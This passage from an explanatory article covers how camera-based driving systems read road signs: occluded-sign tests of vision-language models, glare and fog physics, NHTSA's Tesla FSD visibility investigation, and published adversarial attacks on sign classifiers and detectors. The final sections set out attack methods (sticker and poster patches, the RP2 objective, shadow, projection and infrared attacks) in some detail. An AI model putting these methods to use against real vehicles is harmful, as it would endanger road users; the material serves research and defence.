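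Vision-language models have learned from far more varied pictures, so we might expect them to do better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explain 30 British signs. An opaque block covered part of each sign, either at a random position or rising from the bottom edge. GPT-4o also scored each answer out of ten against a reference description, then separately judged whether the two had the same meaning.

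| Share of the sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Of these, share that failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 44% | 32% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 27% |
| 30% | 8% | 63% |
| 20% | 9% | 55% |
| 10% | 5% | 54% |

Scores fell most steeply as the visible part of the sign shrank from 50 to 30 per cent. Below 30 per cent, few answers scored well, and most of those that did were wrong by the stricter standard, so a convincing explanation of a barely visible sign deserves little trust. Scores fell more gradually when the block covered the sign from the bottom up, because the text and symbols near the top stayed visible longer. The results combine four ways of prompting the model, one of which did much worse than the rest, and current models may well do better.

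The 5 per cent in the last row is not comparable with the human results from 2018. Those volunteers saw small pieces scattered across the whole object and chose from five broad categories, whereas a single block can hide everything that distinguishes one sign from another. None of the sign experiments described here tested people on the same covered pictures. People probably still read heavily covered signs better than current systems do, especially when they can see the junction, but nobody has measured how much better.

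### Covered signs on real roads

Road agencies have to deal with all of this damage for human drivers. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) trains a vision-language model to inspect signs for these agencies. Its categories include sun-faded paint, graffiti, dents, crooked mounting and branches across the edge, and it counts dense foliage in front of a sign as severe. Of the 706 damaged signs in the training set, 300 are clean signs with damage added by computer, and the team photographed only 89 itself, in Columbia, Missouri. The researchers deliberately picked out damaged signs, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are.

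Large road tests can be equally uninformative on this point. The camera and lidar system that grades how much of a sign is covered missed only 0.49 per cent of signs in 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. But the paper describes using those grades to remove badly covered signs from its benchmarks, on the grounds that no system could be expected to detect them. The miss rate may therefore exclude many of the badly covered signs, which are the most relevant here.

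No public investigation appears to have traced a crash to a car's software missing or misreading a stop sign because something covered it. Cars using driver assistance have run stop signs and crashed, but the published accounts do not identify a covered sign as the cause. Such a case would be hard to prove without the car's own recordings, because police can record that a branch hid the sign but not whether the software detected and correctly identified it.

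## What do glare, fog and darkness do to a camera-based car?

Glare, fog and darkness can spoil the whole picture at once, making it harder to detect cars and pedestrians as well as signs. A leaf on a sign hides only part of that sign. A US investigation into Full Self-Driving, which began after a Tesla killed a pedestrian, covers crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust.

### Too much light

Each cell of a camera's sensor turns light into electrons, and the camera measures how many have collected by the end of the exposure. Suppose a cell can hold 10,000 electrons. When the low sun is behind a stop sign, the sign's face is in shadow, and its light might produce only 100 electrons in a cell. A patch of sky 500 times as bright would produce 50,000, but the cell saturates at 10,000. Anything bright enough to fill a cell comes out the same white.

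Cutting the exposure to a fifth brings the sky back into range but leaves the sign with only 20 electrons. Photons arrive at random moments, so a count that averages *N* varies by about the square root of *N*, here between 4 and 5. The electronics add a few more electrons of noise, so the letters on the sign may no longer stand out. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and faintest light it can record in one picture. Many car cameras extend it by combining a long exposure with a short one, though objects that move between the two can have doubled edges.

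Saturation also changes colours, because a pixel's red, green and blue values reach their limit at different exposures. The numbers below are an invented example for a red traffic light, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Exposure | Red | Green | Blue | Colour in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 75 | 25 | Red |
| 4 times too long | 255 | 255 | 100 | Yellow |
| 16 times too long | 255 | 255 | 255 | White |

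A network can still use the lamp's position in its housing, if the housing is visible.

### Stray light and fog

Some of the light from a bright source, even one just outside the picture, can scatter inside the lens and land on the wrong parts of the sensor. Coatings reduce this lens flare, but any lens can produce it. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists manufacturing flaws and tiny scratches among the causes. Dust or a greasy film on the windscreen scatters light in much the same way.

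Part of the flare spreads evenly across the image like a veil. If the white letters of a sign produce 200 electrons per pixel and the paint around them produces 40, their contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.67. A veil that adds 5,000 electrons to both reduces the contrast to 0.016. Software can subtract the average veil, but not its random variation, which is about 72 electrons per pixel, nearly half the 160-electron difference between the letters and the paint. Flare can also form streaks and coloured discs, which may look like lamps.

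Fog also lowers a sign's contrast, because its droplets scatter daylight towards the camera and scatter away some of the light coming from the sign. In uniform fog, the share of contrast that remains is *e* to the power of −3*d*/*V*, where *d* is the distance to the sign and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains.

| Distance to the sign | Contrast left, visibility 100 m | Contrast left, visibility 50 m |
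|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 32 m | 38% | 15% |
| 16 m | 62% | 38% |

In the thicker fog, the sign keeps only about a seventh of its normal contrast at 32 m, the braking distance from 50 km/h. Driving closer restores the contrast, and a slower car has more time to do so. Getting closer helps less with flare, which doesn't depend on the distance to the sign and lasts as long as the sun shines on the lens.

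In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry's trailer without braking. According to Teslarati, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky. The low contrast was in the scene itself, so a perfect lens would not have increased it.

### Too little light

At night the camera collects fewer photons, so noise makes up a larger share of what it measures. A cell with 10,000 electrons varies by about 1 per cent, and one with 100 varies by about 10 per cent. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the picture. In a thirtieth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm. In the camera from the earlier examples, this shifts the image of a sign 20 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side by about 9 pixels. A letter stroke 4 cm wide covers about 4 pixels, so the letters smear into each other.

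A road sign's reflective surface sends headlight beams back towards the car, which makes the sign much easier to find than an unlit pedestrian. But the returned light can be so strong that the sign saturates in the image while everything around it stays black. An exposure long enough to show the dark road may also make a red traffic light look yellow or white.

### Tests with simulated weather

Researchers can't control the weather on a real street, so many of them add bad weather to video by computer. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, took 49 short videos of Belgian roads and used film-effects software to add 12 kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths. Including the originals, the resulting collection, CURE-TSD-Real, has 2,989 videos. They then tested the two best programs from a 2017 competition. The table shows how much the share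 of signs each program found dropped compared with clean video.

| Disturbance | Fall for the first program | Fall for the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 98% | 66% |
| Rain | 100% | 35% |
| Haze | 100% | 2% |
| Snow | 87% | 14% |
| Dirty lens | 87% | 8% |
| Darkening | 52% | 0% |
| Colours removed | 100% | 10% |

Overexposure was among the worst disturbances for both programs, as the physics would suggest. The first also failed completely without colour, while the second performed almost as well as before. Haze and rain, which also weaken colours, hurt the first program just as badly.

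The second program is less robust than it looks. It found only 7 per cent of the signs in clean video, perhaps the largest and clearest ones, while the first program found 29 per cent. Both figures are far below those of current systems, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The simulation also simplifies the physics. Its haze is a grey overlay that the team positioned by hand, and its darkness comes from dimming daytime video, which does not add the image noise of real night footage. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) compares the simulated effects with real photographs. The two look similar to a human viewer, but a detector may respond to them differently.

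Later research tried to correct the image before looking for signs. *DFR-TSD* (2020) took this approach to rain, snow, haze, lens blur and dirt on the lens. The tests described earlier, one in simulated rain and darkness and the other on full videos, suggest that newer detectors have similar weaknesses, but neither test isolates the effect of glare.

### Flashing lights

At night, an emergency vehicle's very bright lights flash several times a second against a dark background. Feldman and colleagues cite 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances or fire engines. To find out whether the lights could have contributed, they mounted blue and red flashing lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They kept the lights off for 15 seconds and on for the next 15, then ran four widely used detectors on each frame.

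With the lights off, the four detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them fluctuated and sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. If the software discards detections with confidence below 0.5, the car disappears in some frames and reappears in others.

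A further experiment linked the swings to the lights. With a set of blue lights, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the same lights measured the same rhythm. According to the paper, the flare changes the colours of the car in the picture, and the detector's confidence changes with them. The effect depended on the type of light. Under blue lights, one detector recognised the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames, but under red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of frames.

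Daylight weakened the effect. The researchers filmed another car from 5 m away as night fell, and one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in complete darkness. Tracking software, which should bridge short gaps between detections, did not help in their test. Existing programs for removing flare made the pictures look better but did little to improve detection, and they were too slow for driving. A system that combines flare removal with a second detector trained on pictures of emergency lights worked better. With two of the detectors they tried, it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest by 0.33.

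These results do not explain the 16 crashes. The researchers used Tesla's camera but had no access to Tesla's detector, and they tested detectors trained on general photographs. They also name driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes. NHTSA told them it was aware that some driver assistance systems had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its scheme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. That answer doesn't address the ordinary case of a police car stopped in the road with its lights on, which involves no attack.

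### How a car can notice that its view is poor

A detector that misses a car in thick fog returns no box, which is also the correct result on an empty road, so the driving software can't tell the two apart from that output alone. To detect poor visibility, it has to examine the image itself, for example by measuring how many pixels are saturated or how much contrast is left. NHTSA's questions to Tesla suggest that the company uses classifiers trained on examples of conditions such as fog, glare and dust, and that the system reacts when a classifier's output exceeds a threshold.

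The threshold for warning the driver is hard to set. At 30 frames a second, the software checks 108,000 frames an hour, so an error in one frame out of 10,000 would cause about 11 false alarms an hour, and drivers would soon ignore them. Waiting for two seconds of consistently bad frames removes most of these errors, but at 65 mph the car travels 58 m in that time. If the driver then takes a second and a half to react, the car covers another 44 m before it starts to brake. A useful warning therefore has to come when visibility begins to worsen, while the detectors may still be working well.

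Condensation inside a camera is harder to notice than fog on the road. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it forming between the lens and the outer cover, where the software sometimes fails to detect it. The site is strongly critical of Tesla and gives no figures for how often this happens.

### The US investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance to the agency, and four of these reports described Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA estimated that about 2.41 million vehicles had the system and asked whether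 FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

Over the next 17 months the agency collected more cases. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that in December 2025 the agency asked for data on 22 incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) mentions a March 2026 request about eight incidents. Tesla argued that publishing its answers on reduced visibility would cause "substantial competitive harm", so most of the public information comes from NHTSA's summaries.

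On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, having listed nine crashes that involved one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on degradation detection, which Tesla introduced when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

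The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Those three crashes might still have happened, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

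The same day, the agency opened the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002) of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The second summary called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) applies the agency's concerns to both the original and updated versions of degradation detection. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related. According to Just Auto, NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, but it can close the case afterward instead.

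The nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven with FSD in glare or fog. People driving without FSD crash in these conditions too. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. The failures described in the published summaries involve vehicles and a pedestrian, not signs or traffic lights, although the software that reads signs depends on the same cameras.

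### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility after the first sign of it, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. These figures would show whether the warnings come early enough. Another request asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

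In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to see any studies behind that decision, since a driver who is looking at the road may miss a silent message on the screen. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene.

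NHTSA now wants the test records and messages connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla included in its answers to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The agency believes the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests a case in favour of radar, but the contents are not public, so it is unclear how strong the evidence was or whether it concerned conditions like those in the nine crashes.

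NHTSA's other request is for a technical description of "direct photon counting" and a list of the cars and software versions that use it. Tesla said in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the term means that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture, it could preserve faint detail that ordinary processing discards. It could not recover anything from a saturated cell or remove the random noise that stray light adds.

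Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers, including those on radar, photon counting and the individual crashes, to 23 September. As of early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. Electrek says the usual limit for an engineering analysis is 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

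Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November. The company claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that it gives no baseline. Even with a baseline, a single figure for all driving would reveal little about how the system performs in glare and fog.

### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too?

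Tesla's argument against radar is that two sensors can disagree. A radar may report something stationary ahead while the camera shows a clear road under a metal bridge. The car brakes unnecessarily if its software follows the radar, but the radar is useless if the software always follows the camera. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He expected a car with only cameras to be safer than one that also had radar.

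Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, who received the messages and wrote the article, replied that it did, and notes that it is now widely available. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk against removing radar. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility.

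In principle, an extra measurement can't make an estimate worse if the software gives it the right weight. Musk's objection is therefore strongest against crude radar and software that weights it badly. The right weight also changes with the conditions. The software should rely more on radar when the sun has blinded the camera, so a car with radar still has to detect reliably when its camera is degraded.

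The sensors also differ in what they can measure at all.

| | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Saturation and flare | Little effect | Some added noise |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Little effect | Shorter range, false echoes from droplets |
| Darkness | Noise and motion blur | No effect | No effect |
| Distance to a car ahead | Estimated from the picture | Measured directly | Measured directly |
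| Shape of a sign | Yes | No | Often, at close range |
| Colour of a sign or traffic light | Yes | No | No |

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog because the droplets are far smaller. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching. But its resolution is coarse, and many older systems ignored most stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs. The Model S in the 2016 trailer crash had radar but did not brake. Lidar has much finer resolution and emits its own light, but fog scatters its pulses almost as strongly as it scatters daylight. Lidar also can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green, because it detects only the reflections of its own infrared pulses.

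Radar might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, depending on the type of radar and whether that vehicle was moving. It would not have made a stop sign readable. If the sun bleaches a red light to white, a map can show where the junction is, and the car can slow down until the view improves. Unless the light broadcasts its state by radio, the colour still has to come from a camera or the driver.

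## How can someone make a car misread a sign on purpose?

The crudest way is to cover a sign or turn it round, but that misleads human drivers too. An adversarial example usually fools the model while people still read the sign correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) drew attention to this problem in deep networks. It tentatively suggested that adversarial images lie close to virtually every ordinary picture but hardly ever occur by chance. If so, a network could score well on test images and still be easy to fool.

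### Changing the picture instead of the network

An attacker reverses the training process, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the picture. Let *x* be a photograph of a stop sign, *f* the classifier, *y*′ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and δ the change to the picture. The task is to find the smallest δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y*′. In practice, programs usually minimise a sum:

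λ‖δ‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*′)

The first term is the size of the change, multiplied by a number λ that the attacker chooses. The second, *J*, is the loss calculated as if *y*′ were the correct label, so it is low when the network gives that wrong label a high probability. A larger λ makes the change harder to see but less likely to work. The program calculates how each pixel affects the sum, adjusts every pixel's value slightly to lower it, and repeats. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the program only has to make the correct label less likely.

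A simple linear classifier shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose its input is a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the score for "speed limit 45" minus the score for "stop", and for a certain photograph of a stop sign it is −3. The attacker adds 0.02 to each number with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from each number with a negative weight, which changes each by about 5 of the 255 steps of brightness. The table shows four of the numbers.

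| Weight | Change to the picture | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.0010 |
| −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.0008 |
| +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.0014 |
| −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.0008 |

These four changes add only 0.004. If the other weights are of similar size, all 3,072 changes add about 3.07, and the lead rises from −3 to 0.07. With just these two labels, the softmax probability of "stop" would fall from 95 to 48 per cent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically adding up to about 0.055, a 55th of the deliberate effect, so ordinary camera noise rarely causes such errors.

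Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If an attacker changes each of *n* pixel values by ε, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score moves by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits.

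Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over small changes. Their fast gradient sign method therefore treats a network as linear. It calculates whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, then, in a single step, changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On one photograph, changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step in an ordinary image file altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time. Other researchers explain this weakness differently.

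These calculations require the network's weights, which a carmaker does not publish. An attacker without the weights can design the change on a similar model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. This is plausible because networks with different designs and training data often misread the same altered pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

### What changes when the sign is real

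An attacker at the roadside can alter the sign, but not the camera's pixels or the scenery behind the sign. Printers cannot reproduce every colour and cameras may not register faint differences, so changes to real signs are usually visible. The attacker relies on people mistaking them for dirt, fading or graffiti.

The biggest difficulty is that the view of the sign keeps changing as the car approaches. Suppose a program tests two alterations to a sign, each from three distances. Alteration A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the first distance but 0.01 from the other two. Alteration B gives it 0.6 from all three. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, and it averages 3.07 for A and 0.51 for B. A program that minimises the average loss therefore picks B, but it would pick A if it tested only from the first distance.

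Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this approach Expectation Over Transformation. At each step, their program applies random rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise to the altered object, then adjusts the alteration to improve the average result. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a network would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many angles, the network labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. The same method made the network label a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. A wider range of views required a larger change to the object.

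### The RP2 objective

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined these ideas in a method for road signs called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. They presented it at a leading computer vision conference in 2018, and it became the best-known attack of its kind. The program looks for the δ that minimises this sum:

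λ‖*M*·δ‖ + NPS(*M*·δ) + the average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·δ)), *y*′)

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| *M*·δ | Confines the change to part of the sign. The mask *M* has a 1 for each pixel that the program may change and a 0 for every other pixel. |
| λ‖*M*·δ‖ | Penalises large changes, as in the basic version. |
| NPS(*M*·δ) | Penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. |
| *xᵢ* | Supplies pictures of the sign from various distances and angles and in different light. |
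| *Tᵢ* | Moves, turns and resizes the change to match the sign's position in picture *xᵢ*. |
| *J*(…, *y*′) | Measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label *y*′. The program averages this loss over all the pictures. |

NPS stands for non-printability score. For each colour in the change, the program measures the distance to every colour on a list of printable colours and multiplies these distances together. If the colour is on the list, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. The score is the sum of these products.

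The mask also disguises the attack, because the attacker can shape it like graffiti. The main difference from the turtle experiment, which simulated all its views, is that the pictures *xᵢ* include photographs of real signs. Eykholt and colleagues added these because they expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects.

### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

The team tested RP2 on two classifiers it had built. The first was a version of LISA-CNN, the small network used in the leaf and snow experiments. This version distinguished 17 types of American sign and labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on the German benchmark, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and labelled 95.7 per cent correctly.

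For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away and driving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The attack success rates below are the shares of images or frames in which the classifier gave the specific wrong label the team wanted, which was a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

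| Classifier | Alteration | Laboratory images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers, abstract | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | Not reported |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers read unaltered stop signs reliably under these conditions, so the alterations caused the errors. But the stickers' 100 per cent success rate is based on 15 photographs, and some of the results were close. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

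The same method worked in the opposite direction. LISA-CNN labelled a right-turn warning sign with an altered arrow as a stop sign in 11 of 15 photographs, and mislabelled the other four. An error like that could make a car brake for no reason.

The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, and no driving software acted on the labels. The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand, whereas a real car uses a detector, which crops less neatly. When they cropped the pictures more randomly, LISA-CNN gave the wanted label in about 70 per cent of cases and GTSRB-CNN in about 60 per cent. The two networks gave some wrong label in 90 and 100 per cent of cases, respectively.

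### Would a detector make the same mistake?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois doubted that such attacks mattered for cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they tested stop signs altered with older methods that did not average over different views. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With one method, the detector found 29 per cent of the altered signs and 65 per cent of the clean ones from half a metre away. From 1.5 m, it found 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the clean ones. The alteration made almost no difference at that distance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the detector also missed most of the clean signs.

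They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. A majority vote over several frames would have removed that error. The researchers acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, since much of it was directed at changing outputs unrelated to stop signs.

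When the first version of RP2 appeared, the group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on its pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones, as Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported. They suggested several reasons:

- Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the RP2 classifiers faced less varied pictures than a detector does.
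- A detector's boxes are rarely exact. The altered pattern shifts about inside the box and has to work in every position.
- The RP2 classifiers used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. With so few pixels, an attacker may have to change fewer of them.
- A detector can also use the surroundings of the sign, which a tight crop removes.

The group claimed only that nobody had yet made a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Within two months, in December, three of the four researchers described altered objects that fooled both detectors, although the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

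The RP2 team also adapted its method to a detector, YOLO v2, which divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. If any one of these boxes scores high enough for "stop sign", the car still detects the sign. The team therefore used the highest stop sign probability in any box as the new loss, and the program lowered it until it fell below the detection threshold. The program also moved and resized the sign within the scene so that the alteration would work in any cell.

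A hiding attack alters a sign so that a detector misses it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported that outdoors, the detector YOLO v2 missed a stop sign covered by an altered poster in 72.5 per cent of video frames, and one with stickers in 63.5 per cent. Indoors, both figures were about 85 per cent. The poster, designed to fool YOLO v2, also worked against another detector, Faster R-CNN, which missed it in 85.9 per cent of frames indoors but only 40.2 per cent outdoors. The tests covered distances up to 30 feet (9 m), and the team left moving vehicles to future work.

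In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues tested altered stop signs from a moving car. They recoloured the red part of printed signs, left the white letters alone, and placed each sign next to a real one in a car park. A phone on the windscreen filmed both signs from about 200 feet (60 m) as the car approached at 5 to 15 mph. Across three videos, each with a different altered sign, the object detector Faster R-CNN found the real sign in all 1,217 frames and recognised the altered one in only one. In most of the other frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, and in some it reported a person, a sports ball or a bird.

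This result counters the claim that a moving camera would defeat the attack, at least when the attacker has the detector's weights. The attack worked much less reliably on other detectors. When the researchers showed seven of them 15 indoor photographs of the third sign, six detected a stop sign in every photograph and the seventh did in 12. The sign designed to pass for a person worked better, and three of the seven detectors missed the stop sign in most photographs.

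Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range of these attacks to 25 m. They tested a hiding attack, which put stickers over 20 to 25 per cent of a real stop sign, and an appearing attack, which used a printed poster. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack worked on a real road.

| Speed and road | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
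| 6 km/h, straight road | 75% | 63% |
| 6 km/h, left turn at a crossroads | 64% | 81% |
| 30 km/h, straight road | 72% | 76% |
| 30 km/h, left turn at a crossroads | 60% | 78% |

We cannot tell from these shares whether a car would stop. At 30 km/h a car covers 25 m in three seconds, or 90 frames at 30 frames a second. If a hiding attack works in 72 per cent of those frames, the detector still finds the sign in about 25. Tracking software might need only a few of these, and a car that remembers signs would not need to detect it again. But the hiding attack worked best at long range, which helps the attacker because late detection leaves less room to brake. In separate outdoor tests with the camera at various angles, it succeeded in 89 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 m and in 70 per cent between 10 and 15 m. Moderate braking from 30 km/h takes about 12 m, so if the detector finds the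 sign only within that distance, it is too late for a gentle stop.

Zhao and colleagues also found support for the Illinois group's point about surroundings. A hiding attack on YOLO v3, a later version of the detector, succeeded in 92 per cent of frames indoors but only 53 per cent outdoors, where stop signs normally stand. When they removed the sign's pole, the outdoor figure rose to 77 per cent. The detector had apparently learned to use the pole and the street as evidence for the sign, and stickers on the sign cannot change those surroundings.

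The Illinois group was therefore right that the first RP2 signs did not fool ordinary detectors, and that success on a cropped picture is weak evidence that an attack would fool a car. It was wrong, though, to expect that changing distances and angles might make a reliable attack impossible. All these detectors had learned from general photographs and none was controlling a car, so the results don't show whether the attacks work on cars that people can buy.

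### Attacks with light

Light can alter what a camera records without leaving anything on the sign, and the attacker can switch it off at any time. The simplest version is an appearing attack in which a projector throws a picture of a sign onto a wall or the road. The team that put a stop sign into a digital billboard also projected these phantom images, and driver assistance systems reacted to them as if they were real.

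Light projected onto a sign is much easier to see at night than in direct sunlight. If a 3,000-lumen office projector put all its light onto a 75 cm stop sign, it would add about 6,400 lux. Direct sunlight provides roughly 100,000 lux, so the projection would brighten the sign by only about 6 per cent. On a street at night, where lamps provide perhaps 10 lux, the projection would be by far the brightest light on the sign.

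In daylight, an attacker can place an object between the sun and a sign so that its shadow makes a classifier mislabel the sign. A program can search for the shadow shape and position that cause the error. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers this way both in edited pictures and outdoors. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a shadow attack with the paper's own printed patch on digital pictures. The shadow caused errors about as often as the patch but changed the average pixel three times as much. That larger change may still attract little attention, because people are used to seeing shadows on signs.

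Infrared attacks work because silicon camera sensors detect light just beyond the red end of the spectrum, which people cannot see. Most colour cameras have a filter that blocks this light, but some car cameras do not. An infrared pattern on a sign appears in these cameras' images as a patch of coloured or white light, while a driver sees a normal sign. Researchers have caused misclassifications by reflecting an infrared laser off a sign, including in tests with a moving vehicle.

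In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto signs without a laser and could choose which wrong label the classifier gave. Their attack succeeded more often than earlier infrared methods in bright light and across various distances and angles. It cost less than 50 dollars, which weakens the argument by Ji and colleagues that attacks with light are too expensive to spread widely. Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for the attack, which scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

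*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a rotating infrared display mounted on the sign. It looks transparent when inactive, and the attacker can change its pattern to fool a different classifier or turn it on only when a chosen car approaches. Unlike a projection, the display is a physical device that someone could find on the sign. A camera with a good infrared filter should resist all these infrared attacks, because very little of the light would reach its sensor.

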